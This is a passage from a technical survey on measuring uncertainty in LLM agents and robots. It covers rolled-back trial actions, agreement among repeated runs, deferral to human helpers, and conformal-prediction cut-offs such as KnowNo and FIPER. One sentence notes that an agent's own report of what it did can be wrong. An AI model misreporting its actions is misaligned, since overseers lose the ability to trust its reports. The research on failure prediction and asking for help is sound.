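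Suppose a user asks an agent to delete inactive accounts. The system runs five candidate commands in transactions and rolls each one back. Four would delete the same 412 accounts. The fifth would delete 9,870, because it also treats accounts with no recorded login as inactive. Grouping the commands by which accounts they would delete gives an entropy of 0.50 nats, even though the fifth command might differ from the others by only a few characters.

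If the user meant two years but all five commands delete accounts that have been inactive for only one year, the entropy is zero. The trial is still useful, because the system can show the user the 412 accounts before it deletes them. She is more likely to notice the error in a list of names than in a command. The system also has to check that the list hasn't changed by the time she approves it.

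### Payments, messages and physical actions

An agent learns much less from a trial when an action's main effects lie outside the computer. A payment service may offer a test mode, which confirms that a call has the right format but not that the customer wants to pay that amount. An agent can draft a message without sending it, but it can't test how the recipient will react. A robot can't reverse a trial in which it breaks a glass.

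Sometimes the agent can split such an action into a reversible step and a final one. With many card payments, the merchant first reserves the money and can still release it before collecting it. An email program can hold a message for a few minutes before sending it. The agent can then defer before the final step, while the helper can still cancel.

Otherwise, the system has to predict outcomes with a physics simulator or a language model and group the candidates by those predictions. Prediction errors can separate equivalent actions or group different ones together. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the outcomes of 90% of actions and its errors are independent. If five candidates would have the same outcome, it predicts all five correctly only 59% of the time, so equivalent actions often appear to differ. A simulator can also leave out an effect that matters. If it doesn't model the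 liquid in a cup, a slow movement and a fast one look equivalent because both leave the cup on the table, even if the fast one spills the liquid.

A language model that predicts the outcomes of its own actions can repeat the mistake that led to them. If it has misread "next Friday", it may predict that the customer will be pleased with a ticket for the wrong date. Venkat and Anjali tested read-only queries, and He and colleagues tested programs, so their results don't show whether agreement among simulated payments or messages would predict success.

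## Experiments that repeat a task and compare the runs

Comparing the candidates for a single step captures only part of an agent's uncertainty, because tasks such as refunds and bookings take many steps. A system can run the whole task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, and measure how far the runs agree. The runs often differ. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, and the score changed on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the variation. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B still produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences in five runs at that setting.

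### Four ways to compare runs

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order, and the system runs the task three times:

- Run A looks up the order, reads the refund policy, cancels the order and replies.
- Run B reads the policy first, then looks up the order, cancels it and sends the same reply.
- Run C looks up the order, reads the policy and replies with a refusal.

**Matching sequences.** The strictest test asks whether two runs took identical actions in the same order. All three runs differ, so the entropy over sequences is 1.10, the highest value for three runs. A softer version counts the edits (insertions, deletions or replacements of one action) that turn one sequence into the other:

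similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer run

**Comparing sets or frequencies.** If S is the set of action types in a run, two runs have a set agreement of

|S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

The Jaccard similarity of two runs is the number of action types they share divided by the number that appear in either. The frequency version is 1 − JSD(q₁, q₂), where q₁ and q₂ give the share of each type among each run's actions and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms so that it stays between 0 and 1.

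**Aligning actions by state.** At each state v that at least two runs reach, the system computes S_v, the share of pairs of runs that take the same action there. If n_v runs reach the state, the score for the whole task is

S_G = Σ n_v · S_v / total number of actions in all runs

A judge, usually another language model, compares two runs and labels them equivalent if they reach the same result. The trajectory equivalence rate (TER) is the share of repeated runs that the judge labels equivalent to a reference run.

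| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-based similarity | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Set of action types | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Frequencies of action types | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Same action in the same state | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Same outcome | 1 | 0 |

Run C, which refuses, is closer to run A on the edit-based and state-aligned measures than the run that harmlessly reorders its steps. State alignment does locate the important difference, which is that after both lookups A cancels the order and C refuses. Comparing types of action gives the right ranking here, but it would miss the error in a run that cancelled the wrong order.

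### Merging runs into a graph

An agent may face different situations at the fifth action of two runs, so *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges ten runs of a task into a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action. A state includes both what the agent has learned and the condition of its environment. In AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, a state consists of the changes the agent has made and the lookups that have returned an answer. States that only one run reaches get a score of zero.

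In one household task, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Its ten runs contained 60 actions but only 11 different states. At the start, the agent looked around in five runs and went straight to a countertop in the other five, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs matched and S_v was 0.44. In all ten runs, it later reached a second countertop and took the same actions from there on. The early disagreement was harmless, since every run succeeded.

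Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B on ALFWorld (household tasks), AppWorld and WebShop (online shopping). They counted a task as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphACM | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
| Stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
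| Agreement of arguments, step by step | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Entropy over identical sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |

GraphACM clearly beat the other agreement measures. Its lead over stated confidence is less certain, since the 95% intervals of the two averages overlap slightly. Entropy over identical sequences was close to guessing in AppWorld, because one extra lookup makes two runs count as different.

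Some of GraphACM's success may come from the length of the runs. In ALFWorld, runs of failed tasks averaged 46 to 48 steps, close to the limit of 50, while runs of successful tasks averaged 15 to 23. An agent that wanders for a long time reaches many states that no other run visits, and each of them lowers the score. Counting steps might also have predicted failure well, but Ma and colleagues didn't include that method in the comparison.

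### Whether arguments matter

When Ma and colleagues ignored arguments and compared only the names of actions, the average AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.794. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, from 0.907 to 0.807. "Go to" makes up 41% to 60% of the actions there, and it reveals little about the agent's decision without the destination. Ignoring arguments helped slightly in AppWorld, where the agents used around 200 different functions. The function names already distinguish most decisions, and requiring arguments to match exactly separates calls that differ only in minor details.

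In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) concludes that variation in the arguments agents pass to tools is harmless. Each of six models ran ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The edit-based similarity of tool names averaged 0.87, while the step-by-step overlap of arguments averaged 0.69. Agents therefore tended to call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. When tool similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The overlap of arguments had no significant relation to correctness.

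The scoring method may explain part of this result. Yagubyan marked a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool, but he checked only key arguments, and only against expected patterns. A change in tools could therefore be enough to fail a run, while many changes in arguments would not make it fail by themselves. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Yagubyan's argument measure predicted success better than his tool-order measure (average AUROC 0.729 versus 0.674). However, the two measures overlap, because runs that call different tools at the same step usually share no arguments there.

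Arguments varied most when the request was vague. Their overlap was 0.52 for requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 for the others. When runs choose the same tools but different arguments, the agent may therefore need to ask the user for details, though Yagubyan didn't test this.

Runs tend to diverge early. In Yagubyan's data, 60% of first differences occurred within two steps, and he suggests comparing the first two calls of a new run with those of a reference run. This check would find much of the variation but not necessarily the failures. In Mehta's experiments, agreement at the second step predicted a correct answer with AUROCs between only 0.49 and 0.60. The first action can also be too uniform to be useful. In τ²-bench, for example, it is usually a message to the customer.

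### Judging whether two runs reach the same outcome

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared outcome judgements with scores that take less compute. It tested five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark and the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task once at temperature 0 and three more times at 0.7. The scores were used to predict whether the first run had succeeded.

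For TER, a small Gemini model compared two transcripts and classified whether they led to the same net changes and answers. It ignored differences in wording, extra lookups and changes that the agent later reversed. Its input excluded the hidden task instructions and whether either run had succeeded. On 1,365 pairs whose equivalence could be determined from the final database, 88% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs. These pairs all included at least one run that reached the correct database state, so the check doesn't measure how well the model compares two failed runs.

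The next table takes the best score of each type for each combination of model and dataset, and averages the AUROCs.

| Type of score | Extra work for each task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of actions | three more runs | 0.705 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | one model call | 0.691 |
| TER | three more runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |
| Token probabilities | none | 0.628 |
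| Agreement of final messages | three more runs and a text comparison | 0.603 |

Choosing the best score after seeing the results favours types of score with many variants. Agreement of actions had four variants and TER had one, so the small difference between them doesn't show that comparing actions is better. TER had the highest AUROC of any agreement score, 0.87, for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks. A larger judge gave 0.89 in the same setting. Comparing final messages worked poorly, probably because an agent's report of what it did can be wrong.

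Measuring agreement between runs has only a small advantage over a single self-assessment, given that it takes three more runs. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score had a higher AUROC than the best self-assessment for all five models, but only the gap for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.87 against 0.43, was too large to attribute to chance. For three of the five models, the number of turns the agent took gave a higher AUROC than the best agreement score, on the assumption that longer runs are more likely to fail. These rankings are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks, but run length is worth trying before repeated runs.

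### Declining works better than voting

Mehta used repeated runs to decide when an agent should decline to answer. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, with ten runs per question. The questions require combining facts from several documents, and the agents could search for titles, retrieve a document or give an answer. In the table, "voting" means returning the most common of three answers, and "declining" means giving no answer unless all three agree.

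| Model | One run: accuracy | Voting: accuracy | Declining: accuracy | Declining: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is the most likely one. If each run has a 60% chance of being right and all wrong runs give the same answer, a majority of three is right 65% of the time. If the chance is 40%, voting lowers it to 35%. Mehta attributes the small gains to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that commit the rest of the run to a wrong path. He contrasts these gains with earlier ones of 5 to 17 percentage points from voting on reasoning problems that a model answers in one turn.

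The unanimity rule also hands over many questions that GPT-5 would have answered correctly. In 100 questions, a single run of GPT-5 makes about 20 mistakes. Under the rule, it answers 55 questions and gets about 7 wrong. Of the 45 it hands over, it would have got roughly 14 wrong and 31 right. Even with a helper who is always right, the rule is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least 3.2 times as bad as a request for help, before counting the extra runs.

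Gemini gained almost nothing from declining to answer, because its runs often agreed on a wrong final answer. The variation in its action sequences was more informative. Gemini was right on 86.5% of questions where its ten runs took at most two different action sequences, and on 41.2% where they took four or more.

Hard questions produce both more errors and more varied runs, which explains part of the relationship between the two. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. Recognising a hard question is still useful for deciding when to defer, but a measure of difficulty that takes less compute than repeated runs might provide some of the same benefit.

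### When runs repeat the same failure

The main objection to all these scores is that an agent can fail in the same way every time. Between 5.5% and 10% of Mehta's questions had a wrong majority answer even though the ten runs took at most two different paths. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so comparing runs would miss a larger share of errors in the more consistent model. Some of these cases may be marking mistakes, because among the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers marked consistently wrong were right but worded differently from the reference.

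Other benchmarks contain similar cases. A coding agent in *SWE-NFI* (2026) scored zero in all five runs, and one model in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) scored 0.10 on an expense task in all three runs.

Bouchard and Chauhan measured how often runs agree, depending on whether they succeed. These are the averages over all τ²-bench tasks:

| Pair of runs | Judged to have the same outcome | Edit-based similarity |
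|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Both fail | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| One succeeds and one fails | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Failed runs agree much less often than successful ones, which is why TER usually works, but they still agree 40% of the time. TER also averaged 0.40 both for tasks that a model never solved in four runs and for tasks that it sometimes solved, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

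These figures also help explain why agreement can do worse than chance at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability q. On average, a successful run agrees with a fraction 0.95q + 0.22(1 − q) of its repeats, and a failed run with 0.22q + 0.40(1 − q). These averages are equal when q is about 0.20. Below that, most repeats fail, so a successful run agrees with fewer of them than a failed run does and looks more doubtful.

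GPT-4o-mini solved 11% of the telecom tasks, and TER predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.34. Qwen2.5-7B solved 20% of the airline tasks, and set agreement predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.22. With more repeats, the AUROCs of Qwen's agreement scores fell further below chance (0.5). GPT-4o-mini had only 12 successes and Qwen had 10, so the exact values are uncertain. An engineer should still check an agreement score on labelled runs of the same agent and kind of task, especially if the agent usually fails.

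### Training an agent to agree with itself

Abichandani and colleagues train a small network to estimate Recursive Semantic Divergence, their bisimulation-like measure of future disagreement, so that the system needs no repeated runs when it scores a new state. They first collect repeated runs of training tasks, and GPT-4.1 labels pairs of actions on the scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (contradictory). The network then learns to predict

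d₀ + 0.8 · d₁ + 0.64 · d₂ + 0.51 · U

from the records of two runs. Here d₀, d₁ and d₂ are the labels for the next three steps, and U is the network's own estimate for the steps after that. To score a single state, the system compares its record with itself. The estimate can be above zero because two runs from the same state may still diverge.

The labels come from a textual entailment test, which had worked badly for grouping single calls, and they depend heavily on which model runs it. Other large language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95% to 98% of pairs, but DeBERTa-v3-large, a standard entailment model, agreed on only 41.6%. GPT-4.1 labelled 97.6% of identical calls as equivalent. It also labelled all 695 sampled pairs of calls to different tools as contradictory, so calls to two lookup tools that return the same record would probably count as a disagreement.

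The score also rises when runs take the same actions in a different order. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first, the disagreement is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, even though both runs end with the same bookings.

Abichandani and colleagues used the score as a training reward and didn't test whether it predicts failure or improves deferral. Training reduced the relative variation in how quickly agents made progress in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50.5%, though each benchmark had only eight test tasks. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on τ²-bench, partly because of one task where the agent began failing more often. Its average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and the spread between runs shrank. Rewarding agreement can therefore make failures more consistent, which may leave less disagreement for a later check to detect.

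### Why agreement may help more over whole runs

On single calls, a likelihood score did at least as well as agreement among ten samples. Over whole runs, agreement of actions did better than token probabilities, with an average AUROC of 0.705 against 0.628. One reason is that small differences between runs accumulate over many steps. The environment's responses can also turn a small difference into a large one, for instance when one search finds the right document and another doesn't.

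Token probabilities also miss failures that develop over several steps. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent looking for cats to adopt in Seattle on a page where the location was already set to Columbus, Ohio. The agent typed "Seattle, WA" after the old text instead of replacing it, and repeated attempts to correct the field failed. Each typing action was well formed and the model remained confident, so a detector based on the model's internal signals never flagged the failure.

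Much of agreement's advantage over token probabilities comes from token probabilities doing worse on whole runs. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on single calls, no lower than most agreement scores for whole runs, although the models and tasks were different. A likelihood score for a run has to combine many turns, and Bouchard and Chauhan found no reliable way to do this. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging over turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23.

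They also tested agreement on the next action by sampling five alternative actions at each of the 647 decision points in GPT-4o-mini's airline runs, without executing them. This agreement predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with 0.65 for TER over complete runs. The gap is consistent with an advantage for using complete runs, but it could easily be due to chance because GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 12 of the 50 tasks.

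### Cost and the need for copies

Mehta estimates that three runs of a HotpotQA question cost $0.03 to $0.15, depending on the model. Those runs averaged about five steps, while the same models averaged between 10 and 82 steps on coding tasks. Ma and colleagues spent about $245 running GPT-5.4-mini ten times on each of 502 tasks, or roughly $0.49 per task. Judging the runs adds little to the cost, at $0.002 per task in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests.

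Three runs are also a small sample. If an agent gives a certain answer 70% of the time, all three runs will give that answer 34% of the time, so agreement among three runs doesn't show that the agent is nearly certain. Using three repeats instead of one raised the average AUROC of TER on τ²-bench from 0.63 to 0.68, and for several models the AUROC was still rising at three repeats.

Repeating a task in a live system could be harmful, since three runs of a refund might pay the customer three times. It would also spoil the measurement, because if the first run cancels an order, the second finds it already cancelled and has to do something else. Mehta's agents searched a fixed set of documents, so their runs couldn't affect each other. An agent that changes a database needs a separate copy of it for each run, isolated in the same way as for trials of single actions.

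The system can then compare the runs and let the agent act in the live environment only if the runs agree. For an irreversible action, the comparison has to finish before the live run begins. Ma and colleagues warn against using agreement alone to authorise actions with serious consequences, because the copies can all contain the same mistake.

Conversations are harder to copy than databases. Bouchard and Chauhan repeated the simulated customer along with the agent, so their scores also reflect differences in what the customer said. A real customer won't have the same conversation four times, and a simulated one may answer differently. Agreement among the copies is therefore weaker evidence about the live run, which may take a path that none of the copies took.

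## Robot experiments with a person to ask

A robot can seldom rehearse a task in a copy of the kitchen, but a person nearby can often answer a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for this situation. In the paper's main example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction doesn't specify which bowl, and the metal one could start a fire.

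### From an instruction to a question

1. A program describes the scene and the instruction to a language model in text, and the model writes four different options for the next action.
2. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model receives the list and a request to name the correct option by its letter. The program reads the probability of each letter.
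4. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. These options form the prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person sees the remaining options and picks one, or stops the robot if none is right.

The person picks the next action, so this is a form of deferring, but in most of the tasks their choice also supplies information missing from the instruction.

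Since every answer is a single letter, a plan doesn't look more uncertain just because it is long. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help more often in all three simulated settings. In the easiest one, it asked on at least 32% of instructions instead of 18%. The list of options also replaces the grouping step of semantic entropy, because the system asks for a few plans that already differ in meaning.

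### Deriving the cut-off

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a set of answers with a chosen error rate. It requires N earlier cases, called calibration cases, in which someone has marked the correct option. For case i, let

κᵢ = 1 − (the model's probability for the correct option)

A large κ means that the model gave the correct option a low probability. Now a new case arrives, whose κ is unknown. If it comes from the same source as the earlier cases, its κ is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 values, from smallest to largest. It is therefore among the k smallest with a probability of at least k/(N + 1). To bring this up to 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the user accepts, choose

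k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Let q be the k-th smallest of the N known values. The prediction set consists of every option whose probability is at least 1 − q, and it contains the correct option with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

With 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest value. Suppose that value is 0.70, which makes the cut-off 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.52 and the metal bowl 0.34, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives "pick up the apple" 0.88, the robot acts. With only eight calibration cases, k would be 9, but there is no ninth value, so the program would have to keep every option.

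This derivation doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With a worse model, the same guarantee holds but the robot asks for help more often. In the kitchen tasks described below, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E whatever the options were. It still produced the right plan in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

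The 90% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. A particular set of 19 has about an 8% chance of giving a cut-off that keeps the correct option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter setting, so that the target rate holds for 99% of calibration sets. A target of 85% then requires calibrating at about 89%. Labelling the 400 cases took them an hour and a half for tasks with one step and four hours for longer ones.

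### Tasks and help rates

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls. Some instructions used an unusual name for an object ("receptacle"), some a vague number ("a few blocks") and some a vague position ("next to the green bowl"). With a target of 85%, the robot asked for help with 18% of the instructions with unusual names, 79% of those with vague numbers and 69% of those with vague positions.

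Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several other ways of deciding when to ask. The closest rival, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their sum exceeds the target. If the top option has a probability of 0.80 and the target is 0.85, it adds a second option and asks, even if that option has a probability of only 0.10. Another method ran 20 different prompts and counted the answers as votes. It did well at some settings but needed 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios none of the 20 votes went to the right option. Two more methods prompted the model, one to list the possible options and the other to state whether it was certain, and neither let the user set an error rate.

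The next experiments used real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, about which it had only partial information. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched items, put them in drawers or threw them away. For a fair comparison, the researchers tuned Simple Set in simulation to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
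|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking clearly helped. In the kitchen, 67 questions per 100 tasks produced 25 more correct plans, or one for every 2.7 questions. KnowNo's advantage over Simple Set is smaller. In the sorting task, with 50 trials per method, KnowNo asked questions in four fewer trials, though it also asked at fewer steps within each trial (58% against 72%). Many kitchen tasks failed despite a correct plan because the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time.

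### Options the user would accept equally

Suppose a user says "Bring me a cola" and would be happy with either brand on the counter. The model assigns Coke and Pepsi a probability of 0.45 each, and the other options share the remaining 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.3, both colas qualify, so the robot asks a needless question. If the program had treated them as one equivalence class with a probability of 0.90, the robot would have acted without asking.

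Now suppose the user says "Put the Coke in the drawer" and has one of two drawers in mind. The model gives the top and middle drawers a probability of 0.45 each. The robot should ask, because the user cares which drawer it picks. A rule that uses only the probabilities can't distinguish this case from the colas, where the user doesn't care.

KnowNo's appendix extends the method to steps with several acceptable options. For each calibration case, the engineer sets κ to 1 minus the highest probability among the acceptable options. If Coke has 0.6 and Pepsi 0.3 and both are acceptable, κ is 0.4. The prediction set for a new case then has a probability of at least 1 − ε of containing the highest-scoring acceptable option. The κ values are smaller than if the engineer marked one acceptable option at random. This raises the cut-off, so fewer options enter the prediction set and the robot asks less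 often.

However, the extension doesn't merge equivalent options. If two of them score exactly 0.45 each, any cut-off up to 0.45 keeps both, and any higher cut-off removes both and leaves an empty set. Either result sends the decision to a person, so a tie between equivalent options always leads to a question.

When the model gives the options unequal probabilities, its biases determine whether the robot asks for help. In one kitchen test, the instruction was "Bring me something to drink", and tea, an energy drink and Pepsi were all acceptable. Only the tea remained as an option, so the robot brought it without asking a needless question. In another, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers. Only "Coke in the top drawer" remained. This happened to be what the user wanted, but the robot should have asked, because the instruction was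 ambiguous. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards top drawers.

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried a more direct remedy in *Introspective Planning*. They asked the model whether each possible subset of the options contained all the valid ones and no others. Five options have 32 subsets, including the empty one. This method doesn't assume that only one option can be right, but they judged it less effective than the ordinary version because it left so many subsets as possible answers. Even a perfect list of valid options would not show whether the user cares which one she gets.

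### Guarantees for tasks with several steps

A 90% guarantee at each step is weak for a whole task, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. Lin and colleagues also show with a counterexample that calibration at every step doesn't imply calibration over a whole run.

KnowNo therefore treats each complete task as one calibration case and gives it the lowest score in the sequence:

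score of the sequence = minimum over steps t of (probability of the correct option at step t)

If the correct options at three steps have probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the sequence's score is the lowest of these, 0.35. The correct option is kept at every step exactly when this score is at least the cut-off. An engineer can therefore compute one cut-off from the sequence scores and apply it at each step without knowing the later steps.

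In the calibration sequences, every earlier action was correct. If the person picks the correct option whenever the robot asks, the robot can leave such a path only at a step where the prediction set lacks that option. The probability that this ever happens is at most ε. The lowest score in a sequence tends to fall as the sequence gets longer, so longer tasks lead to a lower cut-off and more questions. This helps explain why the food-sorting robot asked in 92% of trials although its target was only 75%.

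Having several acceptable options causes a further complication here. A robot told to pick up three blocks can take them in any order, and each order leads to different later steps. In the appendix, the calibration sequences follow the highest-scoring acceptable option at every step. The guarantee holds only if the helper does the same, so Ren and colleagues show her the options in order of probability and ask her to choose the first acceptable one. If she picks a later one because she likes it better, the robot enters a sequence that the calibration doesn't cover.

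*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) applies the same remedy to teams of robots, with the same restriction on the helper. The robots choose their actions in turn, and each takes the earlier choices into account. The tests covered 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. With a target of 90% correct plans, GPT-3.5 reached 94.6% and needed help with 4.4% of decisions. With a target of 95%, it reached 96.6% and needed help with 8.1%. Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, needed help with 25% of decisions at the lower target and 40% at the higher one.

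In one example from Wang and colleagues, a robot had to fetch a bottle of water from a closed fridge, and its prediction set contained two nearly equivalent options, "go to the water bottle" and "go to the fridge". In such cases the robots can choose again in a different order before they ask a person. When a second robot chose first, the set contained only "go to the fridge". Reordering solved two of the five cases the researchers selected, but it works by changing the prompt, and the method doesn't check whether the two options are equivalent.

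### What the guarantee requires

The calibration cases have to resemble the ones the robot will meet. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 instructions with unfamiliar scenes and objects, again with a target of 85%. It succeeded on 85% with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5, though the five-point gap could be chance in a sample this size.

The helper also has to answer correctly. If a robot asks for help on 67% of tasks and the helper makes a mistake on 5% of those, the success rate can fall by about three percentage points. The method cannot detect such mistakes.

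The list also has to include a correct option. When it doesn't, a person who sees KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", can supply the right action, but this burdens the person if the model often omits it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four joint plans for a whole team of robots at each step. At least one plan was valid in 95% of steps with one robot, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Asking for ten plans instead of four didn't help a team of three. Their own method avoids the problem by scoring all 28 available actions for each robot separately.

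The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the option it chooses. The guaranteed rate is an average over all cases. Suppose 80% of instructions are clear and the robot always keeps the correct option, while 20% are difficult and it keeps the correct option only half the time. The overall rate is 90%, which meets the guarantee, but a user who mostly gives difficult instructions gets a much lower rate.

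### Separating ambiguity from danger and error

Liang and colleagues argue that success and help rates do not show what kind of mistake a robot makes. A robot may ask when the instruction is clear, which they measure as the share of clear instructions on which it asks. It may act alone and be wrong, which they measure as the share of its unaided actions that are wrong. It may also ask about the wrong options.

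Introspective planning gives the model worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. People mark all the valid options for each instruction in a training set, and the model writes an explanation of why those options are valid. For a new instruction, the system finds the three most similar examples and adds them to the prompt. Before answering, the model explains which of its options are safe and comply with the request. It can then either name the valid options directly or supply probabilities for a cut-off set by conformal prediction.

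The test instructions include some where safety removes the ambiguity. "Place the tray in the oven" has one sensible reading if the trays are metal and plastic. If someone wants cookies and there is also a glass tray, the robot should ask about glass or metal and leave out the plastic. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen instructions, with a target of 85% for the conformal methods:

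| Method | User's choice in the set | Asks | Asks when the instruction is clear | Wrong when it acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Model lists the valid options | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a percentage point of its target success rate, but was wrong in about a third of the cases where it didn't ask for help. The target covers all instructions together, so successes with a person's help can offset failures without it. An engineer who cares about unsupervised actions needs to measure them separately.

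Introspective planning without a conformal cut-off did best on every error measure, although it has no guarantee. Part of its advantage may come from 400 extra labelled examples, and it cost about twice as much to run as KnowNo in a similar test. In a separate test with only safety-critical instructions, 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 6% for the direct method. A hurried helper might choose an unsafe option from a set with several members, although its presence in the set doesn't lead directly to an accident.

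Another measure counts a prediction set as exact if it lists every option that fits the instruction. A robot that asks "Coke or Pepsi?" therefore gets a perfect score on this measure even if the user would take either. The method reduces questions about clear instructions, but these tests don't show whether it reduces questions about interchangeable options.

### Robots that choose movements

Many newer robot policies learn from human demonstrations and repeatedly generate short sequences of movements directly from camera images, rather than choosing from a list. These *generative* policies can produce quite different movements from the same image. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) describes how this makes their behaviour more variable than that of earlier policies.

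Differences between a robot's sampled movements are often harmless too, because the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and grasp an object from the side or from above. If half of the sampled movements end 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half end 10 cm to the right, their standard deviation is 10 cm. Movements scattered evenly over a range of 35 cm have about the same standard deviation, but many of them would hit the obstacle.

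Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy instead of variance. They divide the possible positions into bins and compute how widely the sampled movements spread over them. With 1 cm bins, the entropy is 0.69 for the two tight groups and about 3.5 for the scattered movements. The bins group nearby movements together, much as semantic entropy groups sentences with the same meaning. Movements to the left and right still fall in different bins, so two good routes look slightly more uncertain than one.

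Their system, FIPER, combines this score with a measure of how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on images from successful runs, and its errors are larger on images unlike those. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds, because the policy may still succeed in an unfamiliar scene.

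The thresholds come from successful runs only, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, because collecting failures could damage the robot or its surroundings. If conditions match those of the calibration runs, conformal prediction ensures that a successful run triggers a false alarm with a probability of at most δ. It sets no such limit on missed failures, whereas KnowNo's guarantee bounds how often a task fails.

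Römer and colleagues tested three kinds of threshold on sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope and pushing a chair. The figures average over values of δ from 1% to 10%:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Average time of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band that varies over time | 72% | 16% | 47% of the maximum run length |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
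| Separate limit for each time step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

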